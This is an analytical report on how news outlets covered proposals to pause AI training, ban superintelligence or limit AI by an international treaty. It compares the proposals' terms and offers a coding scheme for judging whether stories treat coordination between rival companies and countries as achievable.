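# How the news has covered proposals to pause AI, ban superintelligence or limit it by treaty

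## What did the pause letter, the proposed ban and the proposed treaty ask for?

Since 2023, campaigners and researchers have made three well-known proposals to halt part of AI development. An open letter in March 2023 called for a pause of at least six months in training the most capable systems. A one-sentence statement in October 2025 called for a ban on superintelligence, AI that would greatly outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, came with a draft treaty under which governments would limit AI development worldwide.

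All three proposals depend on rivals limiting AI development together, by agreement or under a common rule, so that none loses by holding back alone. A news story can present such a proposal as feasible, unworkable or purely symbolic. Which description is fair depends partly on what the proposal contains, and these three differ a great deal.

### Why a company or country may not stop alone

An AI race is a competition in which each company or country speeds up AI development for fear that a rival will get ahead. Suppose two companies both think that training a much more capable model is dangerous. If only one stops, it loses customers and staff, and the other trains the dangerous model anyway. Each company therefore has a reason to continue for as long as it expects the other to, even if both would gladly sign a deal to stop.

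The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind both the letter and the statement, wrote in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that it believed the leading laboratories would like a pause but might feel competitive pressure to keep training. It believed a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, applies the argument to countries. They estimate that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but enforced nothing elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They add that nobody knows how far today's frontier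 models (the most capable ones at a given time) are from superintelligence.

Both organisations campaign for a halt, so this is an advocate's account of the race. Scher and colleagues think that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone, whoever built it, and they call the apparent gain from cheating illusory. A government that fully shared their belief would have nothing to gain by cheating, but one that saw an advantage in superintelligence, or suspected that its rival did, would want to keep developing it. A workable halt therefore has to change what governments believe about that advantage or let them check on one another, and probably both.

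### The March 2023 letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors. It asked governments to impose the pause if the laboratories could not arrange it quickly.

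The halt was narrow enough that companies could keep selling their existing models and continue other AI research. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also wanted developers to help policymakers create regulators dedicated to AI, a system for tracking large pools of computing power, and rules on liability for harm.

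The pause letter did not explain how to tell, before training a system, whether it would be "more powerful than GPT-4". Nine days later the Future of Life Institute suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy and pausing runs above some threshold, but it gave no number and did not say who would inspect the laboratories. It acknowledged that the wider governance measures would take longer than six months and hoped the pause would help build the political will for them. It rejected the objection that other countries would catch up, saying six months was too short for that.

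The pause letter's precedent was the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA (DNA assembled from different sources). Researchers had halted certain experiments because of possible hazards, and at the conference scientists and government experts agreed which experiments to prohibit and how to do the rest safely. The letter follows the same pattern of a voluntary stop, new rules and then a resumption. But it asks competing companies to stop, so the signatories added government action as a fallback.

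### The October 2025 statement

The Future of Life Institute launched its second appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025, the day Bloomberg published *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only when scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and there is "strong public buy-in".

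The 2023 letter would have stopped the next generation of models, while the later statement would prohibit only superintelligence. A company could comply with the statement while training models far beyond the current ones, so long as nobody counted them as superintelligence, and the statement includes no test for telling in advance. Legislatures or treaty-makers would have to write the prohibition, but the statement does not name any government, company or international body that should act. The signatories also do not specify who would declare that scientists agree, or how much public support is enough.

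The aim, according to a short preface, is to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. This has some practical value in a race, because a company or government is more likely to hold back if it can see that others want to as well. But common knowledge is only a step towards an agreement, and the preface does not contain one.

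Supporters described the demand in different ways. In the institute's launch release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a signatory, calls the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and describes it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. The release also defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, a slightly lower bar than the "essentially all" in the statement's preface. The release is now dated March 2026 on the institute's website, though it belongs to the October launch.

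### The draft treaty

The treaty has two main versions. The book's website has *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose drafters say that they are not policymakers and that their numerical limits are guesses that need further study. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a revised text with a long commentary. When they presented the paper at a 2026 conference, they described the agreement as what the prohibition called for in the October statement "could look like in practice".

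The versions differ most over who decides. The book's draft sets up an International Superintelligence Agency under a council of fifteen states, which settles most matters by majority vote. In the MIRI revision, the council starts with only the United States and China, each with a veto. The MIRI team argues that no agreement could work without those two countries, so the text should reflect their power.

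**Computing thresholds.** Both versions measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary arithmetic steps that a computer performs.

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training a new model would be illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to report the run beforehand, disclose the code, open the training data to supervised inspection and accept monitoring. Under the book's draft, silence from the agency for 30 days counts as approval, unless the agency has asked for more time. Under the MIRI revision, an American and a Chinese inspector must both approve in writing, on site.
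- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone could train freely.
- Further training of models that predate the treaty would have its own ceiling of 10²³ FLOP.

Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they limit computation instead. Their limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about three times that much, and between 50 and 100 existing models had already exceeded the limit. People could keep using those models. The special limit of 10²³ exists because developers have released the weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) of many of them, and nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

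The proposed treaty would require countries to track AI chips, because inspectors cannot enforce a limit on training without knowing where the chips are. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to locate every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and bring it into a declared facility. The country would then have to update its register of clusters every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until the authorities certified their destruction.

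The limit of 16 H100s follows from the training thresholds. Sixteen H100s, running at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. At that speed, someone hiding a cluster just under the limit would need about 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations, where monitoring begins, and about two years to reach 10²⁴, where training is prohibited. Such a cluster cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own one.

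Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100, yet the limit they propose is much lower still. They are more confident about tracking new chips, because a few firms dominate the supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that builds the lithography machines these chips require. Monitors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared facility, and countries outside the treaty would normally receive none.

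Inspectors would check what the chips inside the facilities were doing. The methods listed include cameras, measurements of power use, and repeating a declared computation to check it against the operator's account. If no method gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

**Limits on research.** Restricting computation alone would fail as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a result that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 1.2 × 10²² in four years, barely above the level at which monitoring begins. Single inventions can also cut the requirement suddenly. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut it about sevenfold.

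The treaty therefore restricts research into more efficient or more capable training methods, training across scattered computers, and better AI chips. A research division would place each restricted activity under supervision or ban it. The MIRI revision narrows the restrictions by expressly permitting work on specific applications such as drug discovery. To check compliance, officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations, while whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum. The MIRI team thinks this is feasible because leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. But it admits that a few researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach to AI unnoticed.

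**Inspections and enforcement.** If there were credible evidence of a violation, the council could order a challenge inspection, and the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours. The book's draft requires a majority of the council to approve an inspection, while the MIRI revision requires consensus, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. To partly make up for this, the revision has each of the two countries run its own intelligence effort, with access to everything the treaty's technical body learns.

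The penalties in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, a member state could sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize chips or destroy a facility by military force. These "Protective Actions" may target countries that never joined, and members agree not to treat the actions as aggression. A country may withdraw with twelve months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and it can still be targeted afterwards.

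The book's draft treaty would last indefinitely and sets no condition for lifting the ban, although officials could adjust the thresholds. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions, including strong controls on misuse and a record over several years of solving problems in alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). They expect that the halt may last decades.

They also write that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and that as of mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to accept a halt. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding obligations as support grows. They believe that leaders would act if they understood the danger, but the proposal's detail about chips cannot show whether that is true. They are more confident about the technical side, and say the agreement would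 be enough to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it immediately, though further advances in AI could weaken it.

### The terms compared

| | March 2023 letter | October 2025 statement | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | AI laboratories, then governments if the laboratories do not move quickly | Not specified | Member governments, led by the United States and China in the MIRI revision |
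| What stops | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence | New training above 10²⁴ FLOP, further training of older models above 10²³ FLOP, and research that advances general AI capabilities or weakens verification |
| For how long | At least six months | Until both conditions hold | No fixed term; potentially decades |
| Means of checking compliance | "Public and verifiable", with no method given | None given | Chip registers, monitored facilities, inspections, interviews, whistleblowers and national intelligence |
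| What ends it | No stated condition | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in | No lifting condition in the book's draft; proven alignment methods and controls on misuse among those MIRI suggests |

Only the proposed treaty sets out in detail how parties would verify that the others were keeping the agreement. A journalist who calls all three proposals "a pause" leaves out this difference, which bears most on feasibility. Competitors have an obvious reason to doubt a halt, because rivals might carry on in secret. The treaty addresses that doubt at length, whether or not its answer is good enough, and readers who hear only of a pause will not learn that anyone has tried to address it. Neither the letter nor the statement contained such a scheme, so reporters covering them would have had to get one from the organisers or from specialists in arms control.

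## How can one tell whether a news story treats coordination as possible?

A reporter can describe a proposal accurately without telling readers whether anyone could carry it out. Writers usually imply that a treaty is feasible or foolish through what they mention, whom they quote and where they end the story, rather than saying so outright. Research on news coverage offers some tools for interpreting these choices, and those tools can be turned into a test that two people could apply to the same story.

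### Frames and remedies

In 1993 the communication scholar Robert Entman proposed what became a standard definition of framing. According to the passage from his article in Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)*, a writer frames a situation by selecting some aspects of it and making them more salient, or prominent, than others. A frame can then define a problem, identify its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. Entman's example was the "cold war" frame in American foreign news. Reporters who used it picked out certain civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned their aggression and commended American support for the other side.

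A reporter covering the draft AI treaty might define the problem as superintelligence that nobody can control, identify the race to build it as the cause, blame executives for taking the risk, and present a worldwide limit on training as the remedy.

Entman defined the remedy function as both offering a treatment for the problem and predicting the treatment's likely effects. A reporter can easily do the first without the second, for instance by quoting a call for a ban and then moving on to who signed it. Entman also accepted that a frame may lack some of the four functions.

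Other researchers use the word "frame" more loosely. *News framing*, a survey of the field, includes William Gamson and Andre Modigliani's definition of a frame as an interpretative package built around one organising idea. By that definition, "the AI race" could be the frame of a whole story. Entman's definition suits this question better because a reader can look for the remedy separately.

### Who gains, and whose views count

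Reporters can also cover the contest around a proposal instead of the proposal itself. In *Spiral of Cynicism* (1997), Joseph Cappella and Kathleen Hall Jamieson distinguished coverage of issues from coverage of strategy, which focuses on who is winning and what each side hopes to gain. Researchers call the second kind the strategy frame or the game frame.

Journalists had many chances to treat coordination as possible in September 2026. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for pacing, which means slowing the rate at which AI capabilities advance without stopping it. The heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed with him, but President Trump did not. The headline of TechRadar's *The big AI 'slowdown' battle explained* presents the dispute as a contest between Trump and the three executives. The article later lists outside evaluators, shared safety standards and "kill switches"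 as remedies, which readers who saw only the headline would miss.

Strategy coverage of elections tends to crowd out policy, but with AI the contest is also part of the policy question, because fear of losing it keeps rivals from stopping. The headline of The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*, an explainer by the Associated Press news agency, includes the phrase "No one wants to cede the frontier". The phrase is strategy coverage if the reporter discusses only who would lose ground, but it describes an obstacle to coordination if the reporter also asks whether an agreement could remove the fear.

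Bennett (1990) proposed the indexing hypothesis, which is that American reporters match the range of views in their coverage to the range they find among government officials. Both sides would get space when officials disagree, but outside critics would get little when officials agree, however good their arguments. In the strict form of the hypothesis, each view's share of the coverage follows its share among officials, while in a looser form officials only set the outer limits on which views appear.

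Either form suggests unfavorable coverage of the draft treaty, since Scher and colleagues conceded that neither Washington nor Beijing was ready to accept a halt. A reporter who indexes would treat the treaty as out of reach for that reason alone, and might never ask whether inspectors could find the chips. But the hypothesis comes from the study of American politics, and Sabry's *Unamerican Views* (2017) argues that such models do not apply to the rest of the world. The hypothesis is therefore a poor guide to what a broadcaster in Singapore will do.

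Daniel Hallin's *The "Uncensored War"* (1986), a book on American coverage of Vietnam, sorts ideas into three spheres. In the sphere of consensus, reporters take a view for granted and see no need to find another side. In the sphere of legitimate controversy, they quote both sides and stay neutral. In the sphere of deviance, they ignore an idea or present it as unacceptable. For American reporters, the wish to stay ahead of China might belong to the sphere of consensus, and safety rules for AI companies to the sphere of legitimate controversy. The treaty's last resort, destroying a data centre by force, might well fall in the sphere of deviance.

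Hallin's spheres help a reader avoid two mistakes. One is taking a mocking tone as evidence that a proposal is unworkable when nobody in the story has given a reason. The other is assuming that a reporter who quotes one supporter and one opponent has found out whether the proposal could work.

### A test with four outcomes

The four labels are based on the second half of Entman's remedy, the prediction of its effects. A story counts as *achievable* if it presents rivals as able to limit AI together, *naive* if it presents the attempt as unable to work, and *gesture* if it presents the call as a symbolic act from which nobody expects a result. It counts as *remedy not assessed* if it reports a proposal without indicating whether or how it could be carried out. The labels describe the story's content. They don't show whether the proposal is feasible, or what readers come to believe, which takes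 experiments or surveys to find out.

| Sign | Achievable | Naive | Gesture | Remedy not assessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means of agreement or checking | Present, with some reason to think it would work | Absent, or present only as unworkable | Absent, or beside the point | Absent, or on a list without comment |
| Precedent | A past agreement, as evidence that rivals can cooperate | A past failure, or a past agreement that looks easier | Earlier appeals that changed nothing | None |
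| Objections | Somebody answers the main one | The main one stands | Doubts about sincerity or effect | None about feasibility |
| Last word | Someone who explains how it could happen | Someone who explains why it cannot | Someone who expects nothing to follow | A point unrelated to feasibility |

No single sign is enough to classify a story. Readers should give the most weight to whether it describes ways to check compliance and whether it includes answers to objections, since both bear directly on whether rivals could trust one another. Who gets the last word matters less in a news report than in an explainer or an opinion article, because news writers traditionally put the least important material at the end, where an editor can cut it.

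Stories that call coordination difficult are the hardest to classify, because almost everybody thinks it would be difficult, including people who want it. Such a story counts as treating coordination as achievable only if somebody in it explains how rivals might overcome the main obstacle. Otherwise, it counts as treating coordination as naive, even if its tone is respectful.

Precedents are tricky too, because writers can draw opposite conclusions from the same history. *AI race needs a brake pedal* (The Korea Times, 2026) cites the November 2024 agreement between the United States and China not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. It takes the agreement, which left their rivalry in place, as a sign that rivals can still deal with a shared danger. *Questions mount over what an AI 'slowdown' would look like* (MyJoyOnline) instead cites the campaign for nuclear disarmament, when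 "nobody wanted to go first". Its only answer to the question "Who would police it?" is an "epic level of trust" in the companies. A coder (a person who applies the test) has to record both the precedent and what the writer concludes from it.

A news story can report suspicion about the motives behind a proposal and still treat the proposal as more than a gesture. According to TechRadar, Chinese authorities described the calls for a slowdown as a "Cold War" move to keep the United States ahead. This is an objection to the terms, because a slowdown that kept one country ahead would have a considerable effect. The suggestion in the same article that warnings of AI doom are a marketing stunt comes much closer to treating the calls as a gesture.

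### A worked example

CNA, the Singaporean broadcaster formerly known as Channel NewsAsia, published *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) in its series of explainers on 15 September, three days after Amodei's call. The scores below are based on the headline, the accompanying summary line and the views of one expert, Jungpil Hahn of the National University of Singapore. *DISA in the Media* (2026), from his faculty, NUS Computing, summarises what he told CNA.

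The full headline is about the slowdown, beginning with the reasons for it and ending with "what makes it so difficult". It doesn't present anyone as winning or losing, so a coder would not score it as a game frame. The standfirst mentions the "AI race", but as the thing to slow down.

In the standfirst, an expert says that slowing the race "could be even harder" than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. Under the rule above, this comparison counts as an obstacle, because the expert uses the treaties to show how hard the task is. Some coders could easily disagree and see a precedent, since Washington and Moscow did sign arms treaties while each had missiles aimed at the other. They should write this down, because readers may notice it too.

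The objection comes from an expert, and nothing in the standfirst answers it. According to NUS Computing, CNA drew on several experts, so the doubt about feasibility cannot be explained simply by indexing, in which reporters repeat what officials think.

Hahn suggested a means of checking whether companies have slowed down. He said a real slowdown would show up in the computing power they put into training new models, and that the number of models they release is a poor guide. Computing power is a physical input and therefore hard to hide. Coders could disagree about whether this counts as verification or only as a measure for outside observers. It resembles verification because the draft treaty's chip registers depend on much the same fact, but Hahn's remarks include no inspector and no penalty for a company that carries on. The fairest entry is probably "means of checking, with no one assigned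 to do it".

Hahn also warned that a company might release fewer models while pushing capabilities as hard as before. In that case, he said, the industry "is not slowing down in any way that matters". The gesture box should still stay empty, because Hahn was describing how a slowdown could turn out hollow, and he also told CNA that the industry was reacting to "a real threat".

Two of the signs, how fully CNA set out Amodei's plan and who had the last word, cannot be judged from a headline, a standfirst and one expert's views.

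The provisional label is "naive", because the main obstacle is getting companies and countries to agree, and Hahn's measure would only help catch cheats afterwards. It is a close call. A coder who thinks that fear of cheating is what prevents agreement would give the measure more weight and could reasonably choose "achievable", and a final paragraph about how to begin negotiations could also favor that label. "Naive" is also harsh for an article that uses the word "difficult", so anyone who reports the label should report the article's wording with it.

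With more stories, two coders would label each one separately and then compare their labels. The percentage of matching labels can overstate how reliable the coding is, because some labels match by chance. If each coder picked 80 per cent of stories at random and labelled them *remedy not assessed*, both would give that label to about 64 per cent of stories (0.8 × 0.8). The useful figure is therefore how far their agreement exceeds chance.

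### Why the genre of a story matters

The Korea Times article treats coordination as achievable by almost every sign. Besides citing the precedent, the writer wants a slowdown to allow time for three mechanisms: verification against covert development, independent assessment of dangerous capabilities, and shared monitoring of incidents. The writer also describes "a realistic path" from voluntary pledges between laboratories to binding rules and an international enforcement body. But this is an opinion article by someone who wants a slowdown. Its publication shows that an editor found the argument worth printing, but not what the newspaper's reporters think. If a tally mixed such articles with news reports, a campaign that placed ten opinion articles would seem to have persuaded ten newsrooms.

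The same problem arises with sceptics. In June 2026, three months before the explainer, Hahn wrote a commentary for CNA about an earlier call from Anthropic for a pause. In the text on the NUS website, he argues that competition between the United States and China makes coordinated compliance "strategically irrational" for either country. According to NUS Computing's summary, he also argued that training runs are easy to conceal. This seems to conflict with his later remark that computing power is hard to hide, though both could be true if a single training run is easier to hide than a company's total stock of chips. As an opinion article, the commentary would score naive. CNA's journalists put together the September explainer, in which Hahn was one of several experts. Counting both pieces as "CNA's coverage" would count Hahn's doubts twice and wrongly attribute the views in his commentary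 to CNA.

Genre also affects how much a missing assessment matters. A reporter with 300 words and a deadline may have room only for what was proposed and by whom. The writer of an explainer has chosen to go further, while a reviewer has to judge a whole book, and the remedy may be only one chapter. CNA's *‘Trading chaos for reliability’*, a news report from the same week as the explainer, is mostly about what users of AI would notice, such as longer testing and smaller roll-outs. It would count as *remedy not assessed* except for one sentence, in which Li Jia, an economist at Singapore Management University, says that the later steps of Amodei's plan would need antitrust exemptions and government participation that does not yet exist.

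Even in an explainer, a coder should note who makes each point about feasibility. The Associated Press reporters set out the agreements that Amodei thinks governments could reach, starting with the one he considers most feasible, a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons. He thinks testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still. Most stories wouldn't have room for this much detail about feasibility, and it would push the article towards being coded as achievable. But the ranking is Amodei's, whereas the reporters themselves state the obstacles (competition, profit and Trump's opposition) as fact. Readers may well trust a reporter's statement of fact more than an executive's hopes for his own plan.

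## Does AI news in general describe the technology as unstoppable?

Most people who read about the pause letter or the proposed ban had already seen a good deal of news about AI. If they had read for years that nothing could stop the technology, they would have less reason to take a treaty seriously. Several research teams have analysed this wider coverage. One found that newspapers did treat AI as inevitable, though in a weaker sense than "unstoppable". Others found a growing number of warnings about AI, which are not the same as claims that it can't be stopped. The largest samples all end in 2024 or earlier, so they cannot show how reporters covered the 2025 proposals.

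### Inevitable, but with an open outcome

João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen studied AI coverage in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, the coverage repeatedly presented AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as uncertain, which they call "open-ended technological inevitability". All three newspapers portrayed governments, companies, experts and citizens as struggling for power over AI.

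"Unavoidable" here could mean that AI will change work and schools whatever anyone does, or that companies will keep building more capable models until one is superintelligent. Only the second belief rules out the three proposals. Supporters of the draft treaty can accept that AI will change a great deal, because the treaty would let people go on using existing models. The "open-ended" part of the finding fits the first meaning better, since governments would have little to fight over if they could not affect the outcome.

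Even so, this kind of coverage closes off the question of whether such futures should arrive at all, according to *AI hype in journalism*, Dodds et al.'s editorial for a special issue of the journal *Digital Journalism*. A reporter who takes AI's arrival for granted may ask how governments should regulate the next model but never ask whether anyone should build it.

Magalhães says more bluntly that journalists "ended up serving the interests of Big Tech" by presenting AI as inevitable. He accepts that the companies can push AI into people's lives in ways that are hard to avoid, but thinks newspapers should have given more space to people calling for "radical resistance". In Hallin's terms, he is complaining that reporters left those people in the sphere of deviance.

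The three newspapers often compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. The comparison conveys fear, but whether it makes cooperation look possible depends on what the writer concludes from it. Magalhães and Smit identified a recurring discourse but did not measure the share of stories that contain it. Three prominent newspapers are also a narrow basis for a claim about AI news in general.

### More danger after ChatGPT

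In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) compared AI news from the six months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, on 30 November 2022, with AI news from the six months after. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and *The Times of India*, and used software to tag the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI with "semantic frames". A semantic frame is a stock situation that a word calls to mind, so it is narrower than a frame in Entman's sense. For example, the verb "warn" evokes a situation with a speaker, a topic and a message.

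The share of articles with at least one danger-related frame rose modestly, from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. The sample also grew from 132 articles a month to 842, so the number of articles with such a frame rose from about 50 a month to about 377. The "Warning" frame's share of all frames tripled.

Two coders also labelled 400 of the danger-related sentences by hand, half from each period. Before the launch, one coder judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 per cent of sentences and the other in 31 per cent. Afterwards the figures were 64 and 67.5 per cent. Much of the increase came from sentences about particular misuses such as fraud, which a limit on training new models would do little to prevent. But the share of sentences about broad or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled, to 28 per cent for one coder and 30.5 per cent for the other. Those sentences seem more likely to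 encourage fatalism, because readers who do not know what the danger is cannot judge whether a remedy would work.

People usually issue warnings when they think there is still time to act, so a warning is not in itself fatalistic. The pause letter was also a warning, and it appeared almost four months into the second period, so coverage of it probably accounts for some of the increase. Ryazanov and colleagues do not claim that ChatGPT caused the change, and their comparison cannot separate ChatGPT's effect from the letter's.

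British headlines from the same months were at least as alarming. Roe and Perkins (2023), in *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, sorted 671 headlines published between January and May 2023 into themes. They put 248, or 37 per cent, under "impending danger", and another 26 per cent under explanation, such as what a chatbot is. "Impending" is fairly close to "unstoppable", but the category is broad, including both robots taking jobs and Elon Musk's warning of "annihilation". A headline also leaves little room to mention a remedy, and Roe and Perkins did not code the articles themselves.

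*Landscape of Large Language Models in Global English News*, a much larger study by Xian, Li and colleagues, seems to contradict this picture. It analysed 24,827 articles from January 2018 to November 2023 and found the tone mostly neutral to positive, though more reserved in articles about regulation and security. However, it measured the tone of articles, whereas Ryazanov and colleagues looked for danger language in individual sentences, and a positive article about a product can contain a warning. Its sample also includes 3,076 items, about one in eight, from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute company press releases, and companies rarely express worry when announcing their own products.

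These counts of danger language reveal little about the danger the three proposals were meant to address. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) drew on 42,853 English-language articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. It used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to extract 47,731 reported negative impacts from 16,312 articles. Existential risks, broadly those that threaten humanity's survival, ranked fifth of six categories, above only environmental risks. Societal risks ranked first. If each impact belongs to one category, existential risks made up at most a fifth of the total.

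A reader of this coverage would therefore have seen many harms unrelated to superintelligence. A treaty might have seemed irrelevant to those harms, which is a different problem from seeming impossible. The team could retrieve only about 26 per cent of the articles it sought, partly because of paywalls, so newspapers that charge readers may be underrepresented in the sample.

### Caution in North America

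For *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) collected 8,924 articles mainly about AI, and 4,000 about other subjects for comparison, from 12 English-language news outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The articles date from January 2022 to September 2024. They asked two language models to state the moral of each story in one sentence, then reduce it to a few keywords.

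The North American outlets were *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Washington Post* and Canada's *The Globe and Mail*. Their AI stories had more morals about scepticism, risk, exploitation, greed and bias than those of the other outlets, and fewer about collaboration, community and cooperation. "Cooperation" could mean a hospital working with a software company or Washington working with Beijing, and the analysis does not separate the two, so it is not enough to conclude that American reporters neglect coordination between rivals. Morals about "competitiveness" were also less common in North America, though they would probably be more common if its newspapers mainly urged readers to win the race.

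Piper and Pearman then asked whether North American journalists were especially worried about AI or just negative in general. They coded an article as cautionary if its keywords included at least one from a list, such as "risk", "safety" or "accountability". North American AI articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely to be cautionary than those from elsewhere. They were also more often negative, at 33.1 per cent against 12.8 to 14.7 per cent in the other regions.

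News in one region can be more cautionary than in another just because more of its stories are negative, even if journalists in both regions draw the same lessons from the same kinds of story. Suppose that in both regions 80 per cent of negative stories and 40 per cent of all other stories carry a cautionary moral. If 33 per cent of stories are negative in the first region and 14 per cent in the second, about 53 per cent of all stories in the first will be cautionary, compared with about 46 per cent in the second.

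To correct for this, Piper and Pearman in effect compared articles only with others of the same tone (negative, neutral or positive). The regional gap fell from 15.1 points to 5.0, and stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points when they left out each newspaper in turn. North American articles about other subjects were even more negative, at 40.8 per cent. Piper and Pearman concluded that a generally negative press explains most of the gap.

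North American newspapers may well be negative about everything, but the fall from 15.1 to 5.0 points is weaker evidence for this than it appears. According to the appendix, the models rated whether a story represents *AI* positively, negatively or neutrally, rather than how gloomy the story is in general. A story that portrays AI badly is likely to have a cautionary moral for that very reason, so adjusting for this rating may remove some of the concern about AI that the adjustment was supposed to isolate. The rating also makes little sense for the comparison articles, which are not mainly about AI.

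A cautionary moral doesn't imply fatalism either. Most words on the caution list, including "responsibility", "transparency" and "prudence", describe something people can do. The innovation list includes "adaptation" and "resilience", which are lessons one might draw about a technology nobody can stop. A story could therefore count as innovation if its moral is that readers should get used to AI, and as cautionary if its moral is that governments should stop it.

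After the adjustment, North American outlets no longer differed measurably from those in the Middle East. The largest remaining difference was with the two Chinese outlets, the *South China Morning Post* and the state-run *China Daily*. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2024 study by Van Noort that found a good deal of optimism and national pride in Chinese state-aligned media, but almost no mention of risk. People who relied on such coverage might find a treaty puzzling because they would have read very little about the danger it is meant to prevent.

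### Has anyone counted remedies?

None of these teams coded whether a story explains how rivals could agree to limit AI or check that the others were complying. The closest study, *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026), used software to find topics in millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts from 2018 to 2024, along with 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. It identified three main debates: how developers create AI, whether an AI system is a tool or something more like a mind, and how people should use AI. The third includes whether to slow down or speed up development.

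If that choice is a major subject of debate, public discussion does not simply assume that AI is unstoppable, because people seldom argue about whether to slow something they all think nobody can slow. But much of the argument could be about whether a slowdown is desirable, and a writer can want one while believing that China would never agree. The study also combines journalism with social media and the views of people who work on AI, so its findings do not measure what newspapers print.

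Other researchers use categories with no obvious place for an agreement between rivals. According to Anthis and colleagues, Gilardi and his co-authors proposed four narratives in AI news: existential risk, immediate societal risks, balanced risks, and effective accelerationism, which favours faster development. A story about the draft treaty would probably go under existential risk, along with stories that mention no remedy. *Reframing Big Data and AI in News Media* (2026) identifies six narratives in English and Spanish coverage, including "AI versus human", "surveillance" and "technology as business". Stories about the treaty would be just as hard to find under those headings.

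Dodds et al. report that German news coverage contrasts "European values" with competition between the United States and China. That contrast presents the competition as something other people are doing, and leaves open whether they could stop.

*Multifocal analysis of narratives and representations of the European AI Act* (Meneses-Fernández and Chinea Rodríguez, 2026) examines how Spanish digital newspapers reported the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, including the tension between protecting rights and encouraging innovation. The Act is a remedy for some of AI's risks, but the EU could pass it without the consent of the United States or China, so a reporter could think it workable and still expect any treaty between those two countries to fail.

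## How was the March 2023 pause letter reported?

None of the large studies of AI news counted proposed remedies, so finding out how reporters covered the pause proposal means reading their stories. The letter is dated 22 March 2023, but the Future of Life Institute released it about a week later, and most of the first reports appeared on 29 March. This section uses eight news reports from that week: two by Reuters and one each by the Associated Press, the BBC, *The New York Times*, CNN, *TIME* and *Wired*. They are not a random sample, so the counts below describe only these eight.

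All eight reports said the signatories wanted a pause. Six did not assess whether anyone could carry it out. The other two presented it as naive, though one was a borderline case. None presented it as achievable or as a mere gesture.

### Feasibility in the first reports

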